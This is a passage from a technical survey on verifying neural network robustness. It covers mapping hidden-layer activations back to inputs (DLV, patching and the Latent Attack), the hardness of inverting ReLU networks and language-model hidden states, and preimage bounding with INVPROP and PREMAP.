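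In the third case, a method could choose a different intermediate activation. There can be infinitely many, so trying them one by one might never end. The method could instead try patterns of active and inactive neurons, a search that would end because the number of patterns is finite. In the example, the pattern with h1 active and h2 inactive leads directly to x = 1. But searching over patterns brings back the exponential growth that cutting the network was meant to avoid.

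If DLV wrongly discards a candidate, it may miss a real misclassification and return an incorrect "safe" verdict. This error cannot make DLV report a false misclassification.

The search can miss a misclassification even when it correctly discards candidate hidden values that no input in the perturbation region produces. For example, suppose a network has one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(x), and outputs h, which is wrong above 0.4. The original input is 0.1, and the perturbation region runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The search covers hidden values from −0.4 to 0.6 in steps of 0.5, so it tests −0.4 and 0.6. It correctly discards −0.4 because a ReLU cannot output a negative value. It also correctly discards 0.6, which gives a wrong output, because only x = 0.6 produces it and that input is outside the region. The search therefore reports no misclassification, although x = 0.45 is in the region and gives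 a wrong output.

The steps in this example are minimal, but the example does not contradict Theorem 2, because the class does change along the ladders. Discarding the candidate and then treating the layer as safe would be a mistake. It would be sounder to search the interval between 0.1 and 0.6 again in smaller steps.

### How hard it is to invert several layers

Solving the layers jointly avoids dead ends, but the joint problem is no longer a linear program. The preimage of an activation through one ReLU layer is convex because linear equations and inequalities define it, but the preimage through two layers may not be. In the example above, the preimage of z = 1 is the two points −1 and 1, and their midpoint gives z = 0.

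Lei and colleagues give a similar example of a network with two inputs. Its hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) and h2 = ReLU(3x1 + x2), and its output is ReLU(h1 − h2). The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both give 1, but their midpoint, (0, 2), gives 2.

They also prove that inverting several layers is hard in general. For a four-layer ReLU network with two outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input produces a given pair of output values. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the same puzzle that Katz and colleagues used for verification:

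1. The first two layers limit each of the n inputs to the range from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for true and −1 for false.
2. Each clause has a neuron that equals 1 if all three of its conditions fail and 0 if at least one holds. The neuron subtracts the three conditions' values from −2 and applies a ReLU.
3. One output adds up the clause neurons. The other adds up the absolute values of the n limited inputs.

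We then ask whether any input produces the outputs 0 and n. The second output reaches n only if every limited input is exactly 1 or −1. When that condition is met, the first output is 0 only if every clause holds. Any method that can answer this question can therefore solve the puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange showed that a problem of this kind can be hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. An earlier version of their work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the problem stays hard when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

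This is consistent with the linear program for a single layer, because the two problems start from different information. Lei and colleagues' linear program uses the value of every hidden neuron, which reveals the pattern. In Sälzer and Lange's problem, only the output is known, and many patterns may give the same output. DLV has the second problem once it moves past the first ReLU layer, because it has the activation at the layer it is searching but not the pattern in the layers before it.

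*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) goes further and shows that exact inversion takes exponential time in the number of inputs if the strong exponential time hypothesis holds. This unproved but widely used assumption is, roughly, that no method for solving large logic puzzles of this kind is much faster than trying every combination. The paper adds that a "good enough" input often suffices in practice. That is true for compressing an image, but an input whose activation is only close to a misclassified one may itself be classified correctly.

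Some networks are much easier to invert than these worst cases. Lei and colleagues consider networks with random weights in which each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. About half the neurons in each layer are then active, and each active neuron supplies an exact equation. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so only one input to each layer could have produced its output. When this holds, a method that inverts one layer at a time cannot reach a dead end by picking the wrong input. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

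Their experiments fit this account. They generated random networks with 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs, varied the number of inputs, and ran each setting 200 times. Solving linear programs layer by layer recovered the input in every run with up to 109 inputs, where the hidden layer is about 2.3 times as wide as the input. Gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, failed in every run with 60 or more inputs.

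LeakyReLU networks are easier still to invert. A LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, such as 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero, so the neuron loses no information. If the weight matrix also loses none, each layer has at most one inverse.

These results carry over to verification only in part. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) points out that Lei and colleagues' guarantees require random weights and more non-zero values in each layer than there are neurons in the layer before. Trained classifiers generally don't meet these conditions. Lei and colleagues' exact method also assumes that some input produced the values it starts from, whereas DLV has to find out whether one exists. When a layer is wider than the one before it, an activation has at most one inverse, but few activations have one, because the inputs can produce only a small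 part of the possible activations. An arbitrary change to such an activation will therefore almost always be spurious.

### Results on images

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with a 2.7 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. They used MNIST digits, small colour pictures from CIFAR-10, German traffic signs from GTSRB and photographs from ImageNet.

| Images | Starting layer | Most neurons varied | Outcome |
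|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 150 | Misclassified digits, each found in up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 500 | Misclassified pictures, each found in between a few seconds and 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | 1 | 1,000 | Misclassified traffic signs |
| ImageNet | 2 | 20,000 | Misclassified photographs, but no change of class for one street sign |

On MNIST, DLV found a change of class for most images within 100 changes to the first layer, and for some within 30. In a smaller search by Huang and colleagues, with at most 40 changes, DLV checked every layer through to the output and reported them all safe.

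One experiment on a CIFAR-10 picture increased the number of neurons step by step from 25 to 145 and mapped an activation near the edge of each region back to an image. The network classified the first seven images correctly and the last one as a truck. With up to 500 neurons, people could see the changes in the misclassified pictures. These are still real errors, but some of the pictures might lie outside a perturbation region chosen to exclude visible changes.

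The ImageNet network, VGG16, has about 138 million parameters. DLV made it classify one street sign as a bird house by changing 6,346 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer. For another street sign, DLV found no change of class with 20,000 neurons, which is under 1% of the layer.

The 2017 version of the paper adds a more systematic test on 500 MNIST images, in which DLV took one to two minutes per image. The success rate is the share of images for which DLV found a misclassification.

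| Neurons varied | Share of the first layer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.35% | 52.3% |
| 150 | 0.69% | 79% |
| 450 | 2.1% | 98% |

So for at least 45% of the images, DLV found no misclassification when it varied 75 neurons but found one when it varied 450. A failed search with 75 neurons was therefore poor evidence that the network was robust around an image. The two results are compatible, because varying more neurons means searching a larger region.

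### Why the first layer is a special case

The misclassified digits and pictures that Huang and colleagues show came from the first hidden layer, the easiest layer to map back from. The MNIST network has 12 layers, counting each convolution and each ReLU step separately. Layer 1 is a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Its values are weighted sums of pixels with no ReLU applied yet, so mapping back means solving linear equations.

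The ImageNet search starts at layer 2, which is hardly any deeper than layer 1 because layer 1 of VGG16 only adds a border of zeros around the image. Layer 2 is the first convolution and has 3,211,264 neurons, one for each of 64 filters at each of 224 × 224 positions. In their 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues write that the method scales to networks such as VGG16, but for the mapping back, the experiments support this only for the first convolution.

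The size of the MNIST layer also suggests that DLV's images do not reproduce whole activations. The layer has 21,632 neurons, one for each of 32 filters at each of 26 × 26 positions. Each filter covers nine pixels, so the same nine pixels determine all 32 values at a position. If 31 of those values stay the same, they will normally fix all nine pixels and so the last value too. An activation that changes 150 neurons and leaves the other 21,482 exactly as they were would almost certainly have no preimage.

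DLV did find images, so its solver presumably matched the chosen neurons and let the others vary. This fits the two-dimensional example from the previous section, where adjusting the two inputs can generally give two chosen neurons their new values, but not while keeping the other 18 neurons in the layer fixed.

This would be a sensible way to look for misclassifications, but it undermines the argument that one input is enough to determine the class. Inputs are guaranteed to have the same class only if they agree on every neuron in a layer. In the network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), both x = −0.1 and x = −0.9 give h1 = 0. Their outputs are 0.1 and 0.9, so if outputs above 0.8 are wrong, only x = −0.9 is misclassified.

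If DLV matches only the chosen neurons, the image it tests is one of many that fit, and the solver determines which one. A misclassified image is still a real error, but a correct classification is little evidence about the other images, so a "safe" verdict covers even less than the number of tested activations suggests. Partial matching would also explain why DLV has to run the whole network on an image, since the back part can't classify an activation that is only partly specified.

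Deeper layers pose a different problem because the network narrows. The MNIST network has 21,632 neurons after the first convolution, then 18,432, then 4,608 after pooling and 128 in the next fully connected layer. An activation of a narrow layer can have many possible inverses in the wider layer before it. If inputs can produce only a small part of that wider layer's activation space, as happens just after the first convolution, most of those inverses will be unreachable and a sequential method is likely to reach dead ends.

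The MNIST search with at most 40 changes went through all the deeper layers but returned no misclassification from any of them, so it gives no example of an image recovered from deep in the network. The "safe" verdicts could mean that the deeper activations were classified correctly, or that DLV failed to map some of them back and discarded them. A count of discarded activations at each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

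Repeating the experiment to get that count would take some work because the tool depends on old software. On the code's page, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ask for Python 2.7 and version 1.2.2 of the neural network library Keras, and warn that the tool does not work well with Keras 2.

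## Finding an input that reaches a chosen hidden-layer target

DLV tests many activations near the original one and tries to map each of them back to an image. A more direct approach is to pick a single target activation that gives a wrong output and look for an input that produces it. The main difference between two methods of this kind is that one uses linear constraints to match the target exactly, while the other uses gradient descent to get as close to it as possible.

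### Turning a change of weights into a change of input

Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, start from research on repairing networks. A patch is a small change to some of a network's weights that corrects its output on certain inputs. Khan and colleagues use a patch for the opposite purpose, to make the output wrong, and then look for a change of input that has the same effect as the patch:

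1. Keep the input fixed and find a small change to the weights of a middle layer that makes the output wrong.
2. Record the activation that the patched layer produces. This is the target.
3. Restore the original weights, cut off the layers after the target, and patch an earlier layer so that the remaining network produces the target. The activation of that earlier layer becomes the new target.
4. When the target is at the first layer, solve linear constraints for an input that produces it with the original weights.

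If the last step succeeds, the input produces the first target, which leads to the next one, and so on up to the wrong output.

An invented network with two inputs and two hidden layers shows the arithmetic:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(0.3x1 + 0.75),

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2), g2 = ReLU(2h2).

The network answers A if g1 is larger and B if g2 is larger. For the input (0.5, 0.5) it answers A. Raising the weight in g2 = 2h2 from 2 to 2.2 changes the answer to B and gives the target (g1, g2) = (1.9, 1.98). With the original weight restored, reaching this target requires h1 + h2 = 1.9 and 2h2 = 1.98, so the first layer has to produce (h1, h2) = (0.91, 0.99). A patch can produce these values at the same input by lowering the weight of x1 in h1 from 1 to 0.82 and raising its weight in h2 from 0.3 to 0.48. The final step removes this patch too and solves x1 + x2 = 0.91 and 0.3x1 + 0.75 = 0.99, which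 gives the input (0.8, 0.11).

| Weights | Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.9) | (1.9, 1.8) | A |
| Second layer patched | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.9) | (1.9, 1.98) | B |
| First layer patched | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.91, 0.99) | (1.9, 1.98) | B |
| Original | (0.8, 0.11) | (0.91, 0.99) | (1.9, 1.98) | B |

The last row is a real misclassification, because it uses the original weights throughout.

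### What an exact target costs

No weight in this example changed by more than 0.2, but x2 fell by 0.39. A much smaller change would have been enough. The input (0.44, 0.44) gives (0.88, 0.882) at the first hidden layer and (1.762, 1.764) at the second, so the network outputs B. Lowering both inputs together changes the output with the smallest perturbation because it reduces g1 much faster than g2. The method missed (0.44, 0.44) because its target required g1 to stay at exactly 1.9.

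Khan and colleagues' worked example has the same weakness. It moves the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (1/12, 1/24). Running the new input forward reproduces the target at each layer and changes the output, as intended. But the second coordinate has moved by 11/24, or about 0.46, while the input (0.61, 0.39) also changes the output and moves neither coordinate by more than 0.11. A small patch therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the input, because the size of that change also depends on the weights of the layers before the target.

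This matters when there is a perturbation region. Suppose each input in the invented network may change by at most 0.1. Only (0.8, 0.11) produces the target, and it lies outside the region, so the candidate is spurious. The network still isn't robust, because (0.44, 0.44) is inside the region.

A target may also be unreachable. If the patch raises the weight from 2 to 2.5 instead of 2.2, the final equations give x1 = 1.25 and x2 = −0.475, which are invalid if the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1. As with DLV's candidates, unreachable targets are more likely when a layer is wider than its input. If the first layer is much narrower than the input, such as 50 neurons for 784 pixels, many images usually fit the equations. A solver can then pick the one closest to the original, as long as at least one is within the pixel limits.

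Khan and colleagues keep the constraints linear by fixing in advance which ReLUs are active. This avoids the exponential search over activation patterns, but a failed run proves nothing about the network, because another pattern or another patch might have worked.

### Natural images and counted pixels

Khan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using small networks, and compared it with other ways of generating adversarial inputs. Besides the number of misclassifications, they cared about whether the inputs looked natural and whether the wrong answers were spread over many classes.

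They measured naturalness with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which passes two sets of images through a standard image network and compares the statistics of the resulting features. A lower distance means that the generated images, as a group, resemble the real ones more closely. They measured the spread of wrong answers with Pielou's evenness score, which comes from ecology. The score is 1 if the adversarial inputs fall equally often into every class and 0 if they all fall into one.

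Neither score measures whether a particular image lies in a particular perturbation region. A set of images can have good statistics even if each image is far from its original, and evenness depends only on the labels.

The percentages of pixels changed by each method are also not directly comparable, because they use different units. One figure is 12 out of 3,072 and another is 588 out of 1,024. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, each with three colour values, so the first figure counts colour values and the second counts pixels. The difference is still large after correcting for this, since 12 colour values can belong to at most 12 pixels. But a count of changed pixels doesn't measure how much each one changed, which is what the usual box-shaped perturbation region limits.

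### The Latent Attack

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, drop the requirement of an exact match. Their Latent Attack first looks for a small change δ to the activation F(x) that makes the back part B misclassify it. It then looks for a change μ to the input that makes

|F(x + μ) − (F(x) + δ)|

as small as possible. The attack repeats both steps from the new input, so it chooses a fresh target each time.

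Both steps use projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way of attacking a network directly. PGD computes how the error changes with each value, moves every value a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the error, and clips the result to stay within the permitted distance. In the matching step, it instead moves the values in the direction that brings the activation closer to the target. Each update requires one forward and one backward pass through the layers involved, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network.

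The match doesn't have to be good, because what counts is the class that the whole network gives the final input.

Kumari and colleagues compared the attack with ordinary PGD on adversarially trained networks, which are trained on inputs perturbed by PGD. The table gives the share of test images that the network still classified correctly under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, and by at most about 8 grey levels for the other datasets.

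| Images | Latent Attack | Direct PGD | PGD steps | Hidden layer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.78% | 92.52% | 100 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% | 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% | 10 | 1 |

The Latent Attack did better on MNIST, but the differences on the other two datasets are too small to matter. When Kumari and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps instead of 10 on a CIFAR-100 network trained slightly longer, accuracy fell from 22.72% to 22.21%. That 0.51-point drop is more than three times the Latent Attack's advantage. The layers in the table are the ones where the attack worked best, and all of them are close to the input.

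### Fragile hidden layers in robust networks

The attack grew out of Kumari and colleagues' measurement of whether adversarial training, which makes a network more robust at the input, also makes its hidden layers robust. They attacked the network's later layers on their own, starting from the activations of test images and allowing each neuron to change by up to ε.

Sinha, Singh and colleagues based ε on how much an ordinary attack changes the activations. For each test image, they ran a PGD attack on the input and recorded the largest change in any neuron's activation, then averaged this over the images. The first version of the paper, from May 2019, sets ε equal to that average, while the published version only makes ε proportional to it.

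By this measure, the back parts were less robust than the whole network on every dataset. Robustness generally fell with depth and recovered somewhat in the last layers. Under attack, the whole CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 47.04% and the whole CIFAR-100 network 23.01%. Kumari and colleagues plot the results for the back parts as curves without giving the numbers.

They also estimated Lipschitz constants by adding noise and recording how much the output changed. Adversarial training lowered the whole network's constant but had no consistent effect on the back parts. The whole network's constant is at most the product of the constants of its two parts, so a front part that damps perturbations can make up for a sensitive back part. Kumari and colleagues point out that a network can be robust without having robust parts, although robust parts help.

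The main reason for caution is the shape of the search region. The radius ε is the largest change in any single neuron, but the attack on the back part may change every neuron by that much at once, in any combination of directions. Take the earlier network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), where outputs above 0.8 are wrong, and let the input vary by up to 0.5 from 0. The worst inputs move one neuron by 0.5 and leave the other at zero, so ε is 0.5. A region of that radius includes the spurious candidate (0.5, 0.5), so the back part fails the test even though the network is robust.

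The region may also leave out activations that permitted inputs produce. Kumari and colleagues describe ε as an upper bound, but it is an average, so some of the values averaged exceed it. PGD also looks for inputs that increase the error, and other permitted inputs may move the neurons further. A pass would therefore not establish robustness. A failure inside the region does not establish a fault at the input either, because the region includes activations that no input produces.

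The Latent Attack's results are some evidence that perturbing the input can't produce most of the hidden-layer failures. If it could, searching for inputs that produce them should have beaten direct PGD by a wide margin, but on CIFAR-10 it didn't beat it at all. This evidence is limited because gradient descent might have missed such inputs.

Some hidden-layer weaknesses can, however, be exploited by changing the input. Yu, Gao and Xu (*LAFEAT*, 2021) trained extra classifiers on the intermediate layers of defended networks, then changed the input to make one of these classifiers fail. Against seven published defences reported to be highly robust to PGD, attacking an early layer this way often made the final output wrong too.

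Yu and colleagues' method never produces a spurious candidate, because each step changes the input and computes the hidden values from it. The hidden layer only supplies the direction of search. They suggest that the defences were highly specialised against attacks that use the network's final output, which would explain why a signal from a hidden layer worked better. Their result shows that hidden layers can help to find real counterexamples, but it doesn't validate a test that changes hidden values freely.

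### What a failed match proves

Gradient descent can fail because no suitable input exists, or because it stopped without finding one that does. Experiments in which a suitable input is known to exist can distinguish these explanations, and recent work on language models includes such experiments. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of hidden values at each token's position.

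*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses gradient descent to recover text from the last-layer hidden values of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At each position, the method adjusts a continuous stand-in for the token until its hidden values match the target, then tries the real tokens nearest to it. Every target came from an actual ten-token text, so a matching input always existed and any failure was due to the search.

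With up to 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 nearby tokens to try, the method recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly. A faster setting recovered 35% of texts from a general web collection and 10% from Wikipedia. Doubling the steps to 2,000 and trying up to 10,000 tokens raised the rate on web texts to 97.5%, at 27.5 seconds per token. How many answers this kind of search misses therefore depends on how long it runs.

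Słowikowski and Majewski also found that the remaining mismatch clearly showed whether a recovery had gone wrong. By the end of a text, it differed by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect recoveries. This check is useful, but a large mismatch only shows that the search has not matched the target. With a made-up target, the reason could equally be that no input produces it.

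A solver that covers every possibility can settle that question, but Lei and colleagues showed how hard this becomes beyond a single ReLU layer. Khan and colleagues avoid that difficulty by fixing the pattern of active neurons and the intermediate targets. Their method still needs a solver, but the solver checks only those fixed choices, so, as with gradient matching, failing to find an input does not prove that none exists.

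Covering every possibility takes less computation for text, because each position has a finite number of possible tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses this in an algorithm called SipIt. The hidden values at a position depend only on the token there and the ones before it, so SipIt can find the first token, fix it, and move on to the next. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V trials rather than V^T. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per text, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order.

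If no token fits the first position, no text can produce the target sequence. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu ran this test on steered activations (*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, 2026), which researchers create by adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden values to change its behaviour. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in three small models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt they tried.

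Mishra and colleagues also proved that such failures are to be expected. The possible prompts produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost certainly moves an activation off all of them. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact real numbers, and "almost certainly" refers to the random choice of the model's initial weights. The proof rules out an exact match, but not a prompt that comes close enough to have the same effect, which they leave to future work.

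A different problem with approximate matching is that the closest reachable activation may belong to the original input. When Mishra and colleagues replaced each steered activation with that of the nearest token, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model behaved normally on it. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) found something similar with images in *Readout Representation*. They added random noise to hidden activations and used gradient descent to find an image that matched the result. In the lower and middle layers of the image classifier VGG19, the recovered image stayed within a correlation distance of 0.1 from the original even when the noise had moved the activation by 0.7. This distance is 1 minus the correlation, so 0 means a perfect match in pattern.

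An adversarial target may behave differently, because random noise isn't chosen to cause errors. But the result shows that a large change in a hidden layer can correspond to almost no change at the input. In that case, the matching step in the Latent Attack would discard most of the perturbation that caused the back part to give a wrong output.

The opposite can happen when nothing keeps the input near an original. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) start from the output scores they want and work back through networks trained on MNIST, one layer at a time. When several inputs to a layer would give the output they need, they choose one at random. This method cannot handle transformers, so for those they use a root-finding algorithm that adjusts a random starting image. Both methods end with a forward pass and return an error if the scores are wrong.

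The resulting images score at least 0.9 for the chosen digit, but those from all except the simplest network look like random noise. The networks' confident answers to these meaningless images are a real fault, but the images are not counterexamples to robustness around any particular digit. The layer-by-layer method also requires invertible activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Pattichis and colleagues are working on a version for ReLU networks that uses linear programming.

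## Carrying an unsafe output condition back to the input

Aiming for a single hidden target can fail even when the network is unsafe, because a different target might have worked. Another approach starts from the whole set of wrong outputs and finds all the inputs that lead to any of them, called the preimage. Computing the preimage exactly is feasible only for small networks. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the problem is #P-hard, which roughly means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. Practical methods therefore compute simpler sets that either contain the preimage or lie inside it.

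### Outer and inner bounds

An outer bound contains every bad input in the perturbation region and perhaps some harmless ones, so if it is empty, the network is safe throughout the region. An inner bound may miss some bad inputs but contains only bad ones, so any point in it is a counterexample. Neither a non-empty outer bound nor an empty inner bound is enough to tell whether the network is safe.

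We can compute both bounds for the small network with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and output y = h1 + h2. Suppose x ranges from −0.5 to 1 and outputs of 0.8 or more are wrong, so the bad inputs run from 0.8 to 1. The relaxation gives h1 ≤ (2x + 1)/3 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/3, so y ≤ (x + 2)/3. The output can therefore reach 0.8 only if x is at least 0.4, and the outer bound runs from 0.4 to 1. For the inner bound, h1 ≥ x and h2 ≥ 0 give y ≥ x, so every x from 0.8 to 1 is bad.

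Repeating the calculation with x between 0.4 and 1 shrinks the outer bound to the true range, 0.8 to 1, because h1 is now always active and h2 always inactive, so y equals x. The output condition narrowed the input range, which narrowed the ranges of the hidden neurons, which narrowed the input range further.

### How INVPROP uses the output condition

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) turns this loop into an algorithm called INVPROP, which computes outer bounds. Given an input region X and the set of outputs y satisfying the linear inequalities Hy + d ≤ 0, INVPROP encloses every input x in X whose output f(x) is in that set. For each chosen direction c, it finds a lower bound on c·x over those inputs. Using both directions along each input coordinate gives a box.

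Finding each limit means minimising c·x over the inputs that produce a bad output. Kotha and colleagues replace the ReLUs with the same inequalities as Wong and Kolter, which turns the problem into a linear program. But they also want to tighten the upper and lower limits of every hidden neuron several times, and running a linear-programming solver each time would take too long.

They avoid the solver by moving the output condition into the quantity they minimise. For any γ ≥ 0, with one entry for each inequality,

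min over x in X of [c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d)]

is a valid lower limit on c·x for bad inputs. A bad input makes Hf(x) + d zero or negative, so the added term can't increase the total, and taking the minimum over all of X can only lower it further. The choice of γ affects how tight the limit is but not whether it is valid.

In the small network, the quantity is x + γ(0.8 − y). When γ = 3, the bound y ≤ (x + 2)/3 means the quantity is at least x + 2.4 − (x + 2) = 0.4, which is the limit found above. When γ = 0, the output condition has no effect and the limit is −0.5, the edge of the region.

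After relaxation, a formula gives a lower bound for any chosen γ in a single backward pass through the layers. Gradient ascent then tightens this bound by adjusting γ and the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU from below. The bound remains valid if the ascent stops early, and the calculations run efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs). Setting γ to zero everywhere recovers the ordinary bound propagation in α,β-CROWN, the verifier to which Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP.

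The same formula bounds a hidden neuron when the neuron's incoming value replaces c·x. Ordinary bound propagation can process each layer once, in order, because a layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers. With an output condition, the bounds also depend on later layers, so INVPROP goes through all the layers repeatedly. In one control problem, this repetition reduced the total width of the ranges in a hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the outer bound by four orders of magnitude. However, refining every layer takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth.

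Repetition doesn't help if the bad inputs lie on opposite sides of the region. If x ranges from −1 to 1 in the small network, the bad inputs are at both ends, and the smallest convex set containing them is the whole region. Splitting the region at zero solves this because each half then has its own tight bound. INVPROP can make such splits, but the number of splits needed can grow quickly with the number of inputs.

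To verify robustness, INVPROP assumes that a counterexample exists and uses the wrong answer as the output condition. If the resulting limits contradict one another, no counterexample exists.

### INVPROP on control, robustness and unfamiliar inputs

The largest improvements were in control problems, where the aim was to find the states from which a controller would steer a system into an obstacle. For a system with two state variables traced back ten steps, INVPROP's outer bound had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with 4,021 times for ReBreach-LP, an earlier method. INVPROP took 18 seconds and ReBreach-LP took 43.

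For a drone model with six state variables, INVPROP took 214 seconds and produced a bound with a volume of 0.0000249, while ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds and produced one with a volume of 0.064. Kotha and colleagues describe INVPROP's bound as 257 times tighter, but these volumes imply a factor of about 2,570.

The gains in robustness verification were much smaller. On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, α,β-CROWN proved 149 of the 200 cases without INVPROP and 154 with it. DeepSRGR, which applies the output condition through a linear-programming solver, proved 133. It took an average of 13 minutes to two and a half hours per image, depending on the network, while α,β-CROWN with INVPROP took one to nine seconds. On one of the networks, however, DeepSRGR proved one more case.

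Kotha and colleagues also tested an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. In 116 cases, α,β-CROWN could not finish without tightening the hidden layers' bounds. It proved 48 of these within five minutes each, and INVPROP added six more. To limit the extra work, they applied the output condition only to the last two hidden layers.

The output condition helps more in the control problems than in robustness problems, probably because the input region is larger. A small perturbation region already limits the hidden neurons fairly well, so the output condition adds little. In the control problems, the inputs can be almost anywhere in the valid domain, and the limits on hidden neurons are nearly useless without the output condition.

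The third application was a classifier with an extra output for unfamiliar inputs. Kotha and colleagues bounded the set of inputs that the network accepts as familiar, which guarantees that it flags every input outside the bound.

| Method | Volume relative to the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, one convex shape | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, one convex shape | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, region split in four | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

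After splitting, INVPROP beat the exact solver because the accepted inputs do not form a convex set. A single convex shape that contains them all must also include the gaps between them, even if it is calculated exactly.

### Inner bounds with PREMAP

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes inner bounds as well as outer ones. For an output condition g(x) ≥ 0, it uses bound propagation to find two linear functions, one never above g in the region and one never below it. Inputs where the lower function is at least zero form an inner bound, and those where the upper function is at least zero form an outer bound. In the small network above, the lower function is x − 0.8 and the upper function is (x + 2)/3 − 0.8.

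One pair of linear functions rarely fits the preimage well, so PREMAP repeatedly splits the region and bounds each part separately. It can split the range of an input, or separate the inputs that make a chosen ReLU active from those that make it inactive. At each step, it splits the part with the largest estimated gap between bound and preimage. The combined bounds are valid no matter when the process stops.

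An inner bound contains bad inputs only if the output condition describes wrong outputs. Zhang and colleagues mostly describe correct outputs, so their inner bounds contain inputs that the network certainly handles correctly. The rest of the region is then an outer bound on the bad inputs. Their coverage figures therefore measure how much of the correctly handled set they certified, not how well PREMAP finds counterexamples.

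Coverage is the volume of the bound divided by the volume of the true preimage, so an exact bound has a coverage of 1. Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an updated INVPROP that can also produce inner bounds. The tasks are choosing a parking space and controlling a balancing pole, a lunar lander and an aircraft.

| Task | Method | Inner coverage | Time | Outer coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
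| Parking (average) | INVPROP | 0.909 | 2.4 s | 1.059 | 0.8 s |
| Parking (average) | PREMAP | 0.945 | 1.1 s | 1.081 | 1.1 s |
| Pole | INVPROP | 0.760 | 19.8 s | 1.119 | 224.7 s |
| Pole | PREMAP | 0.766 | 13.3 s | 1.242 | 5.8 s |
| Lander | INVPROP | 0.756 | 325.2 s | 1.378 | 358.4 s |
| Lander | PREMAP | 0.759 | 8.1 s | 1.247 | 50.2 s |
| Aircraft | INVPROP | 0.441 | 360.7 s | 1.876 | 361.2 s |
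| Aircraft | PREMAP | 0.765 | 12.7 s | 1.232 | 8.8 s |

An exact method took 3,175 seconds on average for the parking task, whose network has only two inputs and 20 hidden neurons. PREMAP stops when it reaches a target coverage (0.9 or 1.1 for parking, 0.75 or 1.25 for the other tasks), so its coverage figures are not the best it could achieve.

On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, PREMAP certified about 75% of the correctly classified inputs in 29 seconds when each pixel could change by 0.07, and in 366 seconds when each could change by 0.09. In a separate MNIST test with changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN gave no answer after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage in three seconds. But PREMAP estimates coverage by sampling, and random samples of 784-pixel images could easily miss a small region of misclassified ones. An estimate of 100% therefore does not prove robustness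 without a further check that the certified parts fill the whole input region.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, introduced PREMAP2, a new version of PREMAP that better chooses which neurons to split. It also draws new samples when the parts become small, and uses each split to tighten the limits on earlier layers. They tested it on traffic signs in which a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. They aimed to certify 90% of the correctly classified patches within ten minutes.

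| Network | Tool | Share of cases that reached 90% | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 50% | 310 s |
| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 85% | 109 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 36% | 392 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 70% | 204 s |

On control tasks, the advantage of PREMAP2 depends on the type of split. When Björklund and colleagues had both versions split ReLUs, PREMAP2 reached an inner coverage of 0.465 on the aircraft task in about ten minutes, while the original PREMAP covered nothing. But Zhang and colleagues had already reached 0.751 on that task in 183 seconds by splitting inputs with the original version. For a network with few inputs, the type of split can matter more than the version of PREMAP.

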